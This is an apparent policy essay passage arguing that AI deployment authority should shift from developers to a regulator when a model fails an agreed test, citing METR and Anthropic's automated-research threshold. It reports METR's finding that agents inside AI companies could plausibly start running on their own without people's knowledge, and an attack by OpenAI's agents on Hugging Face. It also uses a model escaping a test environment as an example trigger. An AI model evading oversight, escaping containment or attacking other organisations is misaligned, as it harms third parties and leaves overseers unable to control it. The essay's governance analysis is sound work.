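Evaluators can judge a risk, but they can't make anyone act on it. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR examined internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and concluded in May that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running on their own without people's knowledge. Two months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. METR had not predicted that attack, but nobody who read its warning had a duty to act on it.

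### Letting a test result move the authority

People who disagree about the danger could agree in advance on a test and on what happens if a model fails it. For example, developers might keep the right to release models until one of the models escaped from a standard test environment, after which they would need a regulator's approval. Sceptics should expect to lose little by agreeing to this. If they see a 2% chance that the test will ever trigger a rule that would set them back 20 units, their expected loss is 0.4 units. People who expect the trigger soon would get most of the protection they want, as long as a model fails the test before the damage occurs.

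This can work without anyone changing their mind about extinction. Klainerman, a sceptic, points out that the existence of self-improving programs doesn't prove a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. He could hold that view and still agree that more caution is reasonable once an acceleration has been measured.

Anthropic's policy already contains a trigger of this kind, and METR's November findings show how hard it can be to tell whether it has been met. One way to cross the company's automated-research threshold is for AI progress to double in speed, probably in part because of AI's own work. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the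 acceleration to AI, also with great uncertainty.

Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the automated-research threshold has probably been crossed. In a separate review of Anthropic's August risk report (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but thought the models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold. Whether a model has crossed the automated-research threshold matters because Anthropic's promises to delay cover only models that have, and Anthropic itself decides which models those are.

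A law that transferred authority over deployment from the developer to a regulator based on a test result would have to name the tester beforehand and specify what happens when the result is unclear. Unclear results will probably be common. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Developers would benefit from vague tests if an unclear result left them in charge. Giving the regulator authority in those cases would delay some harmless models, but it would also give developers a strong reason to help build better tests.
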